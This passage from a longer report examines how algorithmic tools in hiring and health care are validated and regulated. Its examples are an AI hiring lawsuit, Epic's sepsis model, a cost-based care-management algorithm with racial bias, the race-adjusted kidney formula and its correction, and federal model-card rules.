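Eightfold moved to dismiss the case in April 2026. It says it makes software that employers use internally to analyse information people have provided, and that it is not a consumer reporting agency (MLex, *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case*, 2026). Much may therefore depend on where the data comes from. A program that only compares a résumé with a job posting looks like an employer's own tool, while a company that gathers information about applicants from elsewhere and gives employers a score looks more like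 a background-check firm. *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports* also raises a possible exemption for information that comes only from the report maker's own dealings with the consumer, which would be harder to claim for scraped data.

The case moved from state to federal court in March 2026, according to AI CERTs. On October 1, *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) described it as still testing whether AI scores fall under the credit-reporting law.

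If Kistler and Bhaumik win, the army dispatcher could gain more than she would from a victory for Mobley. If the ranker's report showed "dispatching experience: 0 years", she could correct it before the freight company made a final decision. She wouldn't have to prove discrimination or find thousands of other people with the same complaint. But the law would let her dispute only the report's accuracy, so the company wouldn't have to lower its cut-off or interview her.

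## The Epic sepsis model and validation in the hospital that uses it

A rejected job applicant may be able to dispute a score weeks later, but a hospital patient who is getting sicker can't wait that long. The important decisions happen within hours, and the patient may not know that software is producing a score. Patients therefore depend mostly on the hospital to test the tool. One of the most thoroughly studied tools is a sepsis model made by Epic, a records software company that had 42% of the US acute care market in 2024, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*.

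### How the model raises an alert

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. According to NHLBI's *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*, it affects 1.7 million American adults a year, and its symptoms, such as fever and a fast heart rate, resemble those of other conditions. The main treatments are antibiotics and fluids. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research linking each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality, so a few hours' warning could save lives.

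Epic released the first version of its model in 2018. It is a formula that weights each piece of information it takes from the patient's record, including any antibiotics, and combines them into a score from 0 to 100. The software recalculates the score every 15 to 20 minutes and alerts the medical team when it reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen. Hundreds of US hospitals had installed the model by 2021, before outsiders had properly tested it.

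### The 2021 test at Michigan Medicine

That year Karandeep Singh and his colleagues at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, published a test of the model in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. They compared its scores from 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019 with records of which patients had developed sepsis. A stay counted as sepsis if it met the criteria the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) uses to track the condition, or if the patient had a diagnosis code for sepsis and, within six hours, two signs of inflammation and one of organ dysfunction.

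The model's AUC was 0.63. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Singh said the figures differed because Epic had defined sepsis differently. Epic had counted patients as having sepsis if their hospitals billed for it, and billing varies between hospitals and departments. It had also set the start of sepsis as the time when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh thought Epic's definition was of little use to hospitals or patients, though he did not think the company had made a mistake in its analysis.

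Michigan Medicine set the threshold at 6. For every 1,000 hospital stays, the results were:

| Out of 1,000 hospital stays | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Patients with sepsis | 66 |
| Patients the model flagged | 181 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 22 |
| Flagged patients who did not have sepsis | 159 |
| Patients with sepsis whom the model missed | 44 |

The model's sensitivity was 33%. Its positive predictive value was 12%, so clinicians would have to evaluate about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Clinicians were already treating most of the patients the model correctly flagged, and only about five in every 22 of these patients had not received antibiotics in time.

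According to Healthcare Innovation, Epic objected that Michigan's low threshold would produce more false alarms. But Epic recommended a threshold between 5 and 8. A higher threshold would have reduced the 159 false alarms, though the model would have missed at least as many patients with sepsis as it did. The choice of threshold doesn't affect the AUC, which is calculated across all possible thresholds.

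### When the model follows the doctor

Suppose a doctor examines a feverish patient at 10:00, suspects sepsis, and orders a blood culture and antibiotics. At 10:15 the antibiotic order raises the model's score from 4 to 9. At 11:00 the patient meets the formal definition of sepsis. A test that compares the score with the definition will count this as a 45-minute warning, although the doctor suspected sepsis before the score rose.

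Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much this matters. They used 77,582 stays at Michigan Medicine, 3,766 of them with sepsis. They treated the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test that helps show how severe sepsis is) as a sign that clinicians already suspected sepsis. In 85% of sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the definition. Kamran and colleagues then calculated the model's accuracy in three ways:

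| Predictions counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All, until the patient left hospital | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before both the definition and the first order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An AUC of 0.47 is no better than guessing. The model could identify patients with sepsis only after clinicians had begun to act. In a news release quoted by Becker's Hospital Review, Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, said that some of the model's data probably "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion that the patient has sepsis".

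Reliance on clinicians' orders explains only part of the drop from 0.62 to 0.47. The researchers built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no orders, and its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. A good part of the drop therefore probably came from having less data early in the stay. Clinicians may also order a lactate test for reasons other than suspected sepsis, in which case the strictest measure excludes some predictions that could have been useful.

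Epic told Becker's that other organisations had used the same model in different ways and published evidence that it improved patients' outcomes. Dutta and colleagues found only one study that suggested this. It compared patients before and after a hospital introduced alerts, and reported 44% lower odds of dying in hospital from sepsis. Dutta and colleagues consider the study highly prone to bias, partly because staff looking out for sepsis may diagnose milder cases.

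Suppose a hospital diagnoses 100 sepsis patients a year and 20 of them die. After it introduces alerts, its staff also diagnose 50 milder cases, and one of those patients dies. The death rate falls from 20% to 14% (21 of 150), even if the same 21 people would have died without the alerts.

### The redesigned version

Epic released a second version of the model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, each built to correct the errors of the earlier ones, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients. Epic trained it to predict sepsis as defined by Sepsis-3, a research definition that requires a suspected infection and worsening organ function. The new version still uses data on medication and procedures, so it could have the same timing problem.

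Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the second version on 227,091 emergency visits and hospital stays at four US health systems. Each system had retrained the model on its own records. The second version had a higher AUC than the first at every site, with a range of 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84. It did almost as well when the researchers counted only predictions made before clinicians ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test. To compare the sites, they found the score at which the model would catch 60% of cases:

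| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AUC before the patient met the definition | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUC before clinicians acted | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value at that threshold | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before clinicians acted, in hours | 7.1 | 3.4 | 1.4 | 3.2 |

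The difference in thresholds is a strong argument for local validation. Michigan would miss 40% of its sepsis cases at a threshold of 14, and more if it copied Emory's threshold of 37. If Emory used Michigan's threshold, it would get many more alerts than it needs to catch 60% of its cases.

The model did better at Emory and MetroHealth, where most sepsis began in the emergency department, than at the large specialist centres in Michigan and Oregon. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports a similar pattern for the first version, which did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several conditions. Sepsis may be harder to distinguish from other problems in people who are already very ill.

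The 60% also leaves out patients who met the definition in their first hour, before the laboratory had returned a blood count, because the model is unreliable without one. These patients made up 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases, so the model would catch about 42 of every 100 cases there (60% of the other 70).

Sepsis-3 limits what these results can show. Researchers identify a suspected infection by looking for a culture and antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis nobody recognised or treated doesn't count as a case, even though an early warning could help that patient most. The definition may also set the start of sepsis too late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey of 153 clinicians who read accounts of real sepsis cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met Sepsis-3.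 A model that gives three hours' warning of Sepsis-3 might therefore alert four hours after they would have started treatment. But the clinicians were reading selected cases in a survey about sepsis, so they may have suspected it sooner than they would on a busy ward.

Researchers at Northwell Health combined earlier studies of Epic's sepsis model and found an average AUC of 0.65. According to TechTarget, Epic replied that most of those studies covered the first version of the model, and pointed to the 2026 results from the four health systems. Those results support the second version. But in August 2025, Epic said that more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first version, while 95, representing 731 hospitals, had moved to the second.

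### Testing on past records, then in silence

A careful hospital starts with its own past records. Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the north-eastern United States, trained the second version of Epic's sepsis model on about 250,000 visits from early 2023. It then tested the model on later patients, because a model that has only learned the details of its training cases can still seem accurate on them.

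Testing on past records can also give a model information it won't have in practice. For example, a database may list a blood result under the time a nurse took the sample, even though the laboratory reported it two hours later. A silent trial avoids this problem by running the model on current patients in real time and storing the scores without showing them to clinicians. The scores can't affect treatment, so they can't affect who later counts as having sepsis.

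Dutta and colleagues ran a silent trial at Mass General Brigham from March to August 2024, covering 198,494 visits. The results depended heavily on the definition of sepsis. The AUC was 0.89 for Sepsis-3, 0.94 for a definition based on Medicare's quality measure and 0.85 for the CDC's definition, and the number of cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832. A hospital should therefore choose its definition before it sees the results, or it may be tempted to pick the one that makes the model look best.

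They also checked the timing problem by counting only predictions made before treatment, and concluded that accuracy did not fall significantly. That is true for predictions made before orders for blood cultures or antibiotics. But for Sepsis-3, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only predictions made before the first lactate test. A separate measure that reflects how many alerts are correct improved, so the mix of patients may also have changed.

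### Choosing a threshold and counting the alerts

A silent trial lets the hospital estimate how much work each threshold would create. At Mass General Brigham, a threshold of 9 gave the best balance between catching cases and avoiding false alarms. It caught 82% of Sepsis-3 cases, typically 3.4 hours early, but flagged 21% of all visits. Across the nine hospitals that would be about 250 patients a day, of whom about 29 would have sepsis. For patients admitted through the emergency department, a threshold of 18 gave the best balance, catching 69% of cases with a positive predictive value of 20%. No threshold raised the positive predictive value above 50%.

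Even these figures may understate the number of false alarms, because they count each visit only once, while the model keeps producing new scores. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) ran the second version silently at three hospitals around Boston without retraining it, using the threshold of 25 that Epic recommends for a first evaluation.

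The researchers counted each of the 31,951 stays once, using a sepsis patient's highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began and ignoring any earlier false alarms. This gave an AUC of 0.86 and about six false alerts for every true one. When they instead checked every hour whether recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.62, with about 24 false alerts for every true one.

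The other studies also found lower accuracy when they assessed individual predictions, but the drop was smaller. Wong and colleagues found AUCs of 0.75 to 0.85 for sepsis within 12 hours, and Dutta and colleagues found 0.84 for sepsis within eight. Both had retrained the model. Tuttle and colleagues also averaged separate results for each hour of the stay, so their result probably doesn't reflect how well the model accounts for sepsis being most common soon after arrival. The retrained model still produced many false alarms. In Wong and colleagues' 12-hour test, its positive predictive value for individual predictions was only 3% to 5%.

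Hospitals often mute further alerts about a patient for several hours. Wong and colleagues recommend this because it substantially reduces the number of alerts, though it doesn't make them more accurate. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.53. If the model wrongly flags a patient at 2:00, it can't issue another alert until 10:00, even if sepsis begins at 9:00. A hospital should therefore include its muting rule in the silent trial.

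### Introducing alerts and watching for drift

After a silent trial, the hospital can introduce alerts one department at a time to find problems before they affect everyone. A 285-bed hospital did this with the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), a sepsis tool from Johns Hopkins University. According to *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, TREWS started in the emergency department and reached the medical, surgical and intensive care units about five months later.

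The hospital then has to watch for drift, a change in accuracy over time. Dutta and colleagues calculated the AUC for each week of their trial and found no drift, but the trial lasted less than six months. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* (2022) describes an analysis by the news outlet STAT in which a sepsis algorithm lost much of its predictive value when the COVID-19 pandemic changed the mix of patients.

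Drift is harder to measure once clinicians can see the alerts. If an alert prompts a doctor to treat an infection before it damages organs, the patient never meets the definition of sepsis and the alert is counted as a false alarm. An alert can also make the model look more accurate by prompting the culture and antibiotics that help a patient meet the definition. Wong and colleagues tested the second version after clinicians had begun to see its alerts, so this second effect could have inflated their results. A large effect is less likely because they found no significant change in sepsis rates and the hospitals had already used alerts from the first version.

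The hospital needs an audit trail that shows what clinicians did after each alert. Without one, it can detect a change in accuracy but can't tell which of these effects caused it.

### Whether the alerts help patients

An accurate alert helps only if it leads a clinician to treat the patient earlier and the earlier treatment improves the outcome. The evidence on this is better for TREWS than for Epic's model because researchers followed the use of TREWS in five hospitals over two years. Clinicians who received an alert could record in TREWS whether they thought the patient had sepsis, and they evaluated 89% of the alerts.

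Among 6,877 patients with sepsis, those whose alerts a clinician confirmed within three hours had a death rate 3.3 percentage points lower than the others, after adjustment for differences between the groups. That is a relative reduction of 18.7%, according to *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*. Use of the tool was also associated with a median time to the first antibiotic order that was 1.85 hours shorter.

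The researchers did not randomly assign patients to quick or slow responses, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Clinicians were more likely to dismiss alerts about sepsis patients whose cases were complex or unusual, and these patients may have been more likely to die anyway. The researchers could adjust only for differences that appeared in the records. For example, a short-staffed ward might respond slowly to alerts and also give worse care in other ways, which the records might not show.

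The mortality comparison also doesn't show what would have happened without TREWS, because it compares quick responses with slower ones in hospitals that all used the tool. It doesn't show that TREWS is more accurate than Epic's model either, since the researchers didn't test the two on the same patients. Johns Hopkins and two of the TREWS researchers have a financial interest in the system through a licence agreement with the company Bayesian Health, so an independent study would be useful.

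The review *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* describes stronger evidence from a randomised trial in Thailand. In the group with machine-learning alerts, 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% in the group with standard care. This is good evidence that alerts can speed up treatment, but faster antibiotics don't necessarily mean fewer deaths. Only three of the 11 studies in the review looked at real-world outcomes.

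The evidence on deaths is encouraging but less certain. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* combined 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death with alerts. In studies that compare patients before and after a hospital introduced alerts, other changes made at the same time, such as better staff training, could explain some of the difference.

A hospital that plans to introduce alerts in stages could get better evidence by randomizing the order in which wards receive them, then comparing deaths on wards with and without alerts. Counting all patients, not just those diagnosed with sepsis, would keep extra diagnoses of mild cases from making the alerts look better than they were.

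## A care-management algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness

A hospital can test a model thoroughly on its own patients and still miss a serious problem if the model predicts the wrong thing. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied a tool that helps US health systems decide which patients get extra help with long-term illnesses. The tool predicted how much a patient's care would cost, and hospitals used that prediction to measure how much care the patient needed. Its cost predictions were accurate, yet it ranked Black patients below White patients who were no sicker.

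### What the algorithm decided

Care-management programmes give people with complex health problems dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use software to find the patients likely to benefit most. Such tools score about 200 million Americans a year, by industry estimates.

Obermeyer and colleagues used 2013 to 2015 records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients, all insured, from one large academic hospital. The algorithm gave each patient a risk score every year. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked the doctors of those above the 55th to consider enrolling them.

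At the 97th percentile of risk scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

To see how this affected places in the programme, the researchers ran a simulation. They swapped healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the cut-off were equally ill. The Black share of the patients automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. These figures are percentages of the selected group, not of all Black patients, and they depend on measuring need by the number of chronic conditions.

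### How an accurate prediction went wrong

The algorithm used a year of insurance claims to predict a patient's total medical costs for the following year. The data included the patient's age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications and past costs. The algorithm did not use race.

Cost partly reflects illness, because sicker people usually need and receive more care. But care for Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less a year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Black patients had lower costs for specialists and inpatient surgery, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the study had insurance, so lack of coverage can't explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients have more trouble arranging transport, time off work and childcare, and that discrimination and distrust of the health system also reduce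 the care Black patients get.

Suppose two patients have the same four chronic conditions, and the programme takes anyone with a predicted cost above $10,000:

| | White patient | Black patient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chronic conditions | 4 | 4 |
| Care next year | Regular specialist visits | Few visits, because she can't get time off work |
| Predicted cost | $12,000 | $7,000 |
| Actual cost | $12,000 | $7,000 |
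| Place in the programme | Yes | No |

Both predictions are exactly right, but only the White patient gets help. If the Black patient's health worsens until she has six conditions, her care may also cost $12,000, which would give her the same score as the White patient.

An audit that checked only the accuracy of the cost predictions would have passed the tool, because its scores were well calibrated for cost among both Black and White patients. Among patients with the median score, costs the following year averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, they averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients.

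An audit of selection rates, like New York's for hiring tools, would have been misleading. Black patients accounted for 12% of the yearly records and 17.7% of the patients automatically identified, so the tool selected them at about 1.6 times the rate of White patients. The impact ratio for White patients would have been 0.63, which would have made them appear disadvantaged. But Black patients in the study averaged 1.9 active chronic conditions, compared with 1.2 for White patients. If the tool had selected patients by illness, the difference in rates would have been much larger.

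### What doctors' review changed

Doctors at the hospital saw information from the records of patients who scored above the 55th percentile and could recommend them for the programme. Of the patients who eventually enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected from choosing at random among patients with similar scores. By the researchers' test, this difference could easily be due to chance.

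Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score level would have raised the figure to 26.9%. The doctors could therefore have corrected the tool even without changing how many patients they took from each level. But enrolment also depended on factors other than their judgement, such as which practice a patient attended.

### Changing the predicted outcome

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three models of their own on the same kind of data. The models differed only in the outcome they predicted, which data scientists call the label. One predicted total costs, one predicted avoidable costs from emergency visits and hospital stays, and one predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up. The table covers the patients each model placed in the top 3%:

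| Predicted outcome | Share of all patients' costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Share of the group who were Black |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the selected group, to 26.7%, and the group had more of the illness that the programme was meant to manage. That share is still far below the 46.5% in the simulation, but the simulation used patients' actual conditions, which are not available when a model makes its predictions.

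The researchers had no contact with the tool's developer until they had finished their analysis. When they shared the results, the developer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients across the country and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The two teams then replaced the cost label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. They kept the same training process and the same inputs, which excluded race. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

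That was a test of a new version, and the paper describes using it in practice only as a goal. The developer also had no obligation to cooperate. Obermeyer and colleagues could find the cause because they had the tool's inputs, its scores, the outcome it predicted and the patients' later health records, a combination outsiders rarely get.

### How common the error is

In 2019, predicting cost was normal practice. Obermeyer and colleagues cite a Society of Actuaries comparison of the ten most widely used algorithms by how accurately they predicted cost. Nonprofit hospitals, universities and government agencies had built similar tools.

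More recent research confirms that the choice of outcome matters but does not show how many tools predict the wrong one. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) describes a measure that developers could use to compare possible outcomes before choosing one. When the researchers used predicted total cost to pick high-risk patients, the measure differed between Black and White patients by 0.47. When they used predicted chronic conditions, the difference was not distinguishable from zero. Among lower-risk patients, however, racial differences remained whichever outcome the researchers used.

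*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) re-examines the care-management case to show how the choice of inputs can also cause problems. For example, a patient's distance from the nearest specialist could improve a prediction of cost, because people who live far away see specialists less often. But including that distance would also lower the scores of people who need a specialist and can't reach one.

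The 2026 review *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* still warns that stand-in outcomes may reflect access to care instead of disease, but it gives no estimate of how often this happens. Nobody appears to have published a count of the care-management tools that still predict cost, or evidence that the industry as a whole has changed.

### The federal rule on patient-care tools

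Since then, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) has made hospitals and other federally funded health organisations responsible for discrimination through the patient care tools they use. The rule implements Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in federally funded health programmes. Organisations must not use such tools to discriminate by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability (AGORA, *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*).

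The rule, as republished on the website CustomsMobile, also creates two continuing duties. The organisation must make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure any of those characteristics, and then to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool. HHS published the rule in May 2024, and organisations had until May 1, 2025 to comply with these duties.

According to Crowell & Moring, the rule covers paper flowcharts as well as software if they support clinical decisions. McDermott's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools* notes that the rule excludes tools for tasks such as scheduling and medical coding, and that HHS doesn't say how often an organisation must check a tool for bias.

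The duty to identify a tool depends on its inputs, but the care-management algorithm's flaw was the outcome it predicted. A hospital would probably still have had to identify the algorithm, because it used age and sex. A similar tool that used only diagnoses and past costs would be subject to the general ban but not to the two duties, even if it produced the same racial gap.

The rule on patient-care tools was still in force in 2026, although its enforcement is uncertain. In October 2025 a federal court struck down parts of the wider 2024 regulation that dealt with gender identity. HHS's *Notice of Vacatur Regarding Certain Provisions* (2026) lists those parts, which do not include this rule, and confirms that the rest of the regulation remains in force. In June, HHS promised to keep enforcing the regulation's protections against discrimination based on race, age and disability.

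The following month, HHS ended disparate-impact liability under Title VI, the older law against racial discrimination in federally funded programmes. It will now consider statistical disparities only alongside other evidence of intentional discrimination. LeadingAge, an association of organisations that care for older people, says the change applies only to Title VI. Milbank Memorial Fund, a health policy foundation, argues that Section 1557 also follows a disparate-impact model.

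The care-management algorithm did not use race, and nothing in the study suggests that anyone meant to disadvantage Black patients. If HHS also required proof of intent under Section 1557, it would have little basis for acting against a tool like this one. The American College of Radiology had already described the department's enforcement intentions as unclear in 2025, after HHS reorganised and removed several compliance guides from its website.

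### A kidney formula that cost patients waiting time

Another medical formula did use race directly, and the US transplant system later corrected past decisions that relied on it. Doctors judge how well the kidneys work partly by measuring creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove from the blood. A formula converts the creatinine level and the patient's age and sex into an estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR). A lower eGFR means worse kidney function.

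The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) traces the race adjustment to a 1999 change in one such formula. The adjustment gave Black patients a higher eGFR than other patients with the same creatinine, age and sex. This made their kidneys look healthier than they were, which delayed diagnosis and transplant referral, according to AONL's *Discontinuation of race-based kidney test helps Black patients on transplant list*.

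It could also delay patients who had already been referred. A person who isn't on dialysis can start to build up waiting time for a kidney when their eGFR falls to 20, and more waiting time means higher priority. Suppose the adjustment raises a Black woman's result by 16%, and her unadjusted eGFR is falling by two points a year. When her unadjusted figure reaches 20, her adjusted figure is 23.2. The adjusted figure won't reach 20 until the unadjusted one has fallen to 17.2, about 17 months later, so she would have that much less waiting time than a White woman with identical blood tests.

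### What the transplant network ordered

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the national waiting list, banned formulas with a race adjustment on July 27, 2022. The ban protected new patients but left existing delays in place. OPTN began requiring hospitals to correct those delays on January 5, 2023, according to a presentation by SRTR, the national registry of transplant data.

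Each transplant programme had a year to search its whole waiting list for Black candidates affected by the old formula. For each candidate, the programme had to find evidence of a date when their eGFR was above 20 with the race adjustment but would have been 20 or lower without it. The network then backdated the candidate's waiting time to that date.

Programmes also had to tell every kidney candidate, whatever their race, about the review, according to OPTN (2025). By January 3, 2024, each programme's director or a deputy had to sign a statement that the programme had notified everyone and submitted all the corrections due. The duty continues for newly listed patients.

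The search was necessary because the network had never recorded which formula each hospital used, according to HRSA, the federal agency that oversees it. This gap in the audit trail meant that hospitals had to look through old laboratory results, though OPTN says patients could sometimes supply the missing information themselves. A Black patient whose doctor had not ordered a blood test at the right time might have no proof of an earlier date.

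### What the correction achieved

HealthDay, describing a 2026 study by Khazanchi and colleagues in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, reports that 21,119 candidates had their waiting time adjusted between January 2023 and June 2025. Epocrates reports that the median gain was 1.7 years. An earlier study described by CU Anschutz found that about 32% of Black candidates' listings received an adjustment in the first year.

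During the study period, 7,484 of the people who gained time received a kidney. Many of them would have had a transplant anyway, so that number overstates the policy's effect. Khazanchi and colleagues compared transplant rates among 181,314 candidates before and after the policy, and estimated that the policy led to 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings of Black candidates. They didn't randomise the policy, so other changes in the transplant system could account for some of the increase.

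The study found no significant change in transplants from deceased donors for other candidates, ConsultantLive reports. L. Ebony Boulware, a physician who was not involved in the study, wrote in a commentary that the results suggest the policy did not harm people of other races. That is encouraging but hard to prove. A kidney that goes to one person can't go to another, and a loss spread across the other candidates would be harder to detect than the gain among Black patients, who made up 31% of the candidates. If all their extra kidneys would otherwise have gone to the other 69%, that group would have lost only about 2.4 transplants per 1,000.

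The ban on the old formula seems to have helped new patients too. Two years after it took effect, OPTN (2024) found that Black patients were more likely to get onto the list and qualify for waiting time. But the gains in transplants have since levelled off, according to ConsultantLive, and experts blame continuing barriers to getting listed. Hospitals have also varied in how consistently they make the adjustments, according to Boston Medical Center. The correction applies only to candidates on the list, so it can't help people who died before it began or whose doctors never referred them.

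### The patients nobody told

The transplant network could identify the people it had to compensate because they were on a waiting list, and changing a date could give them back what they had lost. Care-management patients had not applied for anything, so a Black patient who scored just below the cut-off in 2014 received no rejection. She had nothing to appeal and no reason to suspect that a score had affected her care.

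Obermeyer and colleagues used her hospital's old scores, diagnoses and laboratory results to show that patients like her were sicker than their scores indicated. The hospital could have used the same records to find the patients it had passed over and offer places to those who were still ill. The paper describes plans to improve the tool for future patients, but no attempt to find the earlier ones. A place offered in 2019 would still have come too late to prevent an emergency admission in 2015.

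## What US hospitals are told about a predictive model

A hospital might have questioned the care-management algorithm before using it if it had been labelled "predicts next year's medical costs". Since January 2025, a federal rule, HTI-1, has required labels of roughly this kind for many predictive tools in American hospitals. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the part of HHS that runs the certification programme for medical records software, issued the rule. A newer rule, HTI-5, ends this requirement on December 28, 2026.

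### What the label contains

Certification is voluntary for software companies, but hospitals rely on certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. More than 96% of US hospitals use certified systems, according to Health IT Answers' *HHS Finalizes Rule to Advance Health IT Interoperability and Algorithm Transparency*.

Under HTI-1, a certified system that comes with a predictive tool must give its users 31 pieces of information about it, called source attributes. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists the main ones. They cover who built the tool and who paid for it, what it is for, its known risks, the data it learned from, how well it performs, and how the developer will maintain it. People often call the result a model card. Here is part of an invented one for a tool that warns of acute kidney injury:

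| Source attribute | What the hospital might read | Can the developer mark it unavailable? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Output | Chance of acute kidney injury within 48 hours | No |
| Intended use | Adults on general wards; informs a doctor's decision | No |
| Uses to avoid | Patients on dialysis | No |
| Training data | 140,000 stays at two university hospitals; 9% of patients were Black | No |
| Approach to fairness | Developer compared sensitivity by sex and race | No |
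| Results at the training hospitals | AUC 0.84 | No |
| Tests at other hospitals | Not available | Yes |
| Results on this hospital's patients | Not available | Yes |

According to ONC's *Decision support interventions*, the company that sells the certified records system must fill in the card for any predictive tool it supplies as part of that system, even if another company developed the tool. If the hospital builds a tool or buys one separately, the system must have a place for the same information, but the company doesn't have to supply it.

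Developers can mark some fields unavailable, including those a hospital most needs to judge whether the tool will work on its own patients. A hospital that sees a blank still learns that it may be the first to test the tool outside the place that produced it. The rule sets no minimum for accuracy or fairness, so a tool with an AUC of 0.55 could have a complete and lawful card.

### How HTI-5 removes the label

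In December 2025 ONC proposed dropping 34 of its 60 certification criteria and revising seven others. One revision would "fully remove" the model card requirements, according to ONC's summary, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. The final rule dropped only 14 criteria but still removed the model card requirements. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that developers also no longer have to keep the information up to date or show that they manage their tools' risks.

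ONC published the rule on October 28, 2026. It takes effect on December 28, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Department of Health and Human Services*. Until then, developers must still supply the source attributes. After that, they can keep publishing model cards voluntarily or because their customers insist.

### The arguments over removing it

According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC's reasons were that clinicians rarely opened the cards while treating patients, that the paperwork discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms falls under the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal nondiscrimination rule. The law firm Reed Smith notes that ONC also cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility in its proposal.

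HHS expects HTI-5 to save $1.55 billion, the present value of saving about $108 million a year forever. That estimate covers the whole rule, so it doesn't show how much the model cards cost. The EHR Association (2026), which represents companies that make records software, welcomed several of the changes but didn't mention the cards in its statement.

A large majority of the public comments on the cards opposed removing them. Some pointed out that the main readers were the hospital staff who choose, buy and oversee software, not doctors treating patients. This is a good answer to ONC's first argument. Guidance from ONC (2024) allowed hospitals to limit access to the source attributes to a select group of users, so low use at the bedside was partly to be expected. But this doesn't prove that the cards did much good. A count of how often a hospital committee had read a card and then rejected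 a tool or restricted its use would be better evidence.

The argument about the nondiscrimination rule is weaker. ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) described the agency's new requirements as a source of information that could help clinicians comply with the rule. HTI-5 keeps the hospital's duty to reduce the risk of discrimination from its tools but removes one of the easier ways to fulfil it.

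Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their purchase agreements and to ask for them again with every update. A large hospital system can probably get a vendor to agree to this. A small rural hospital on a standard contract may not have the bargaining power.

### What the FDA publishes about AI devices

Hospitals have another source of information about tools that the FDA reviews as medical devices. Most AI-enabled devices reach the market through the 510(k) process, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. The FDA then posts a summary online that anyone can read, including patients, whereas HTI-1 only requires developers to show the source attributes to users of the software. But the summaries don't follow a fixed list of questions about training data and fairness, and many leave out basic facts.

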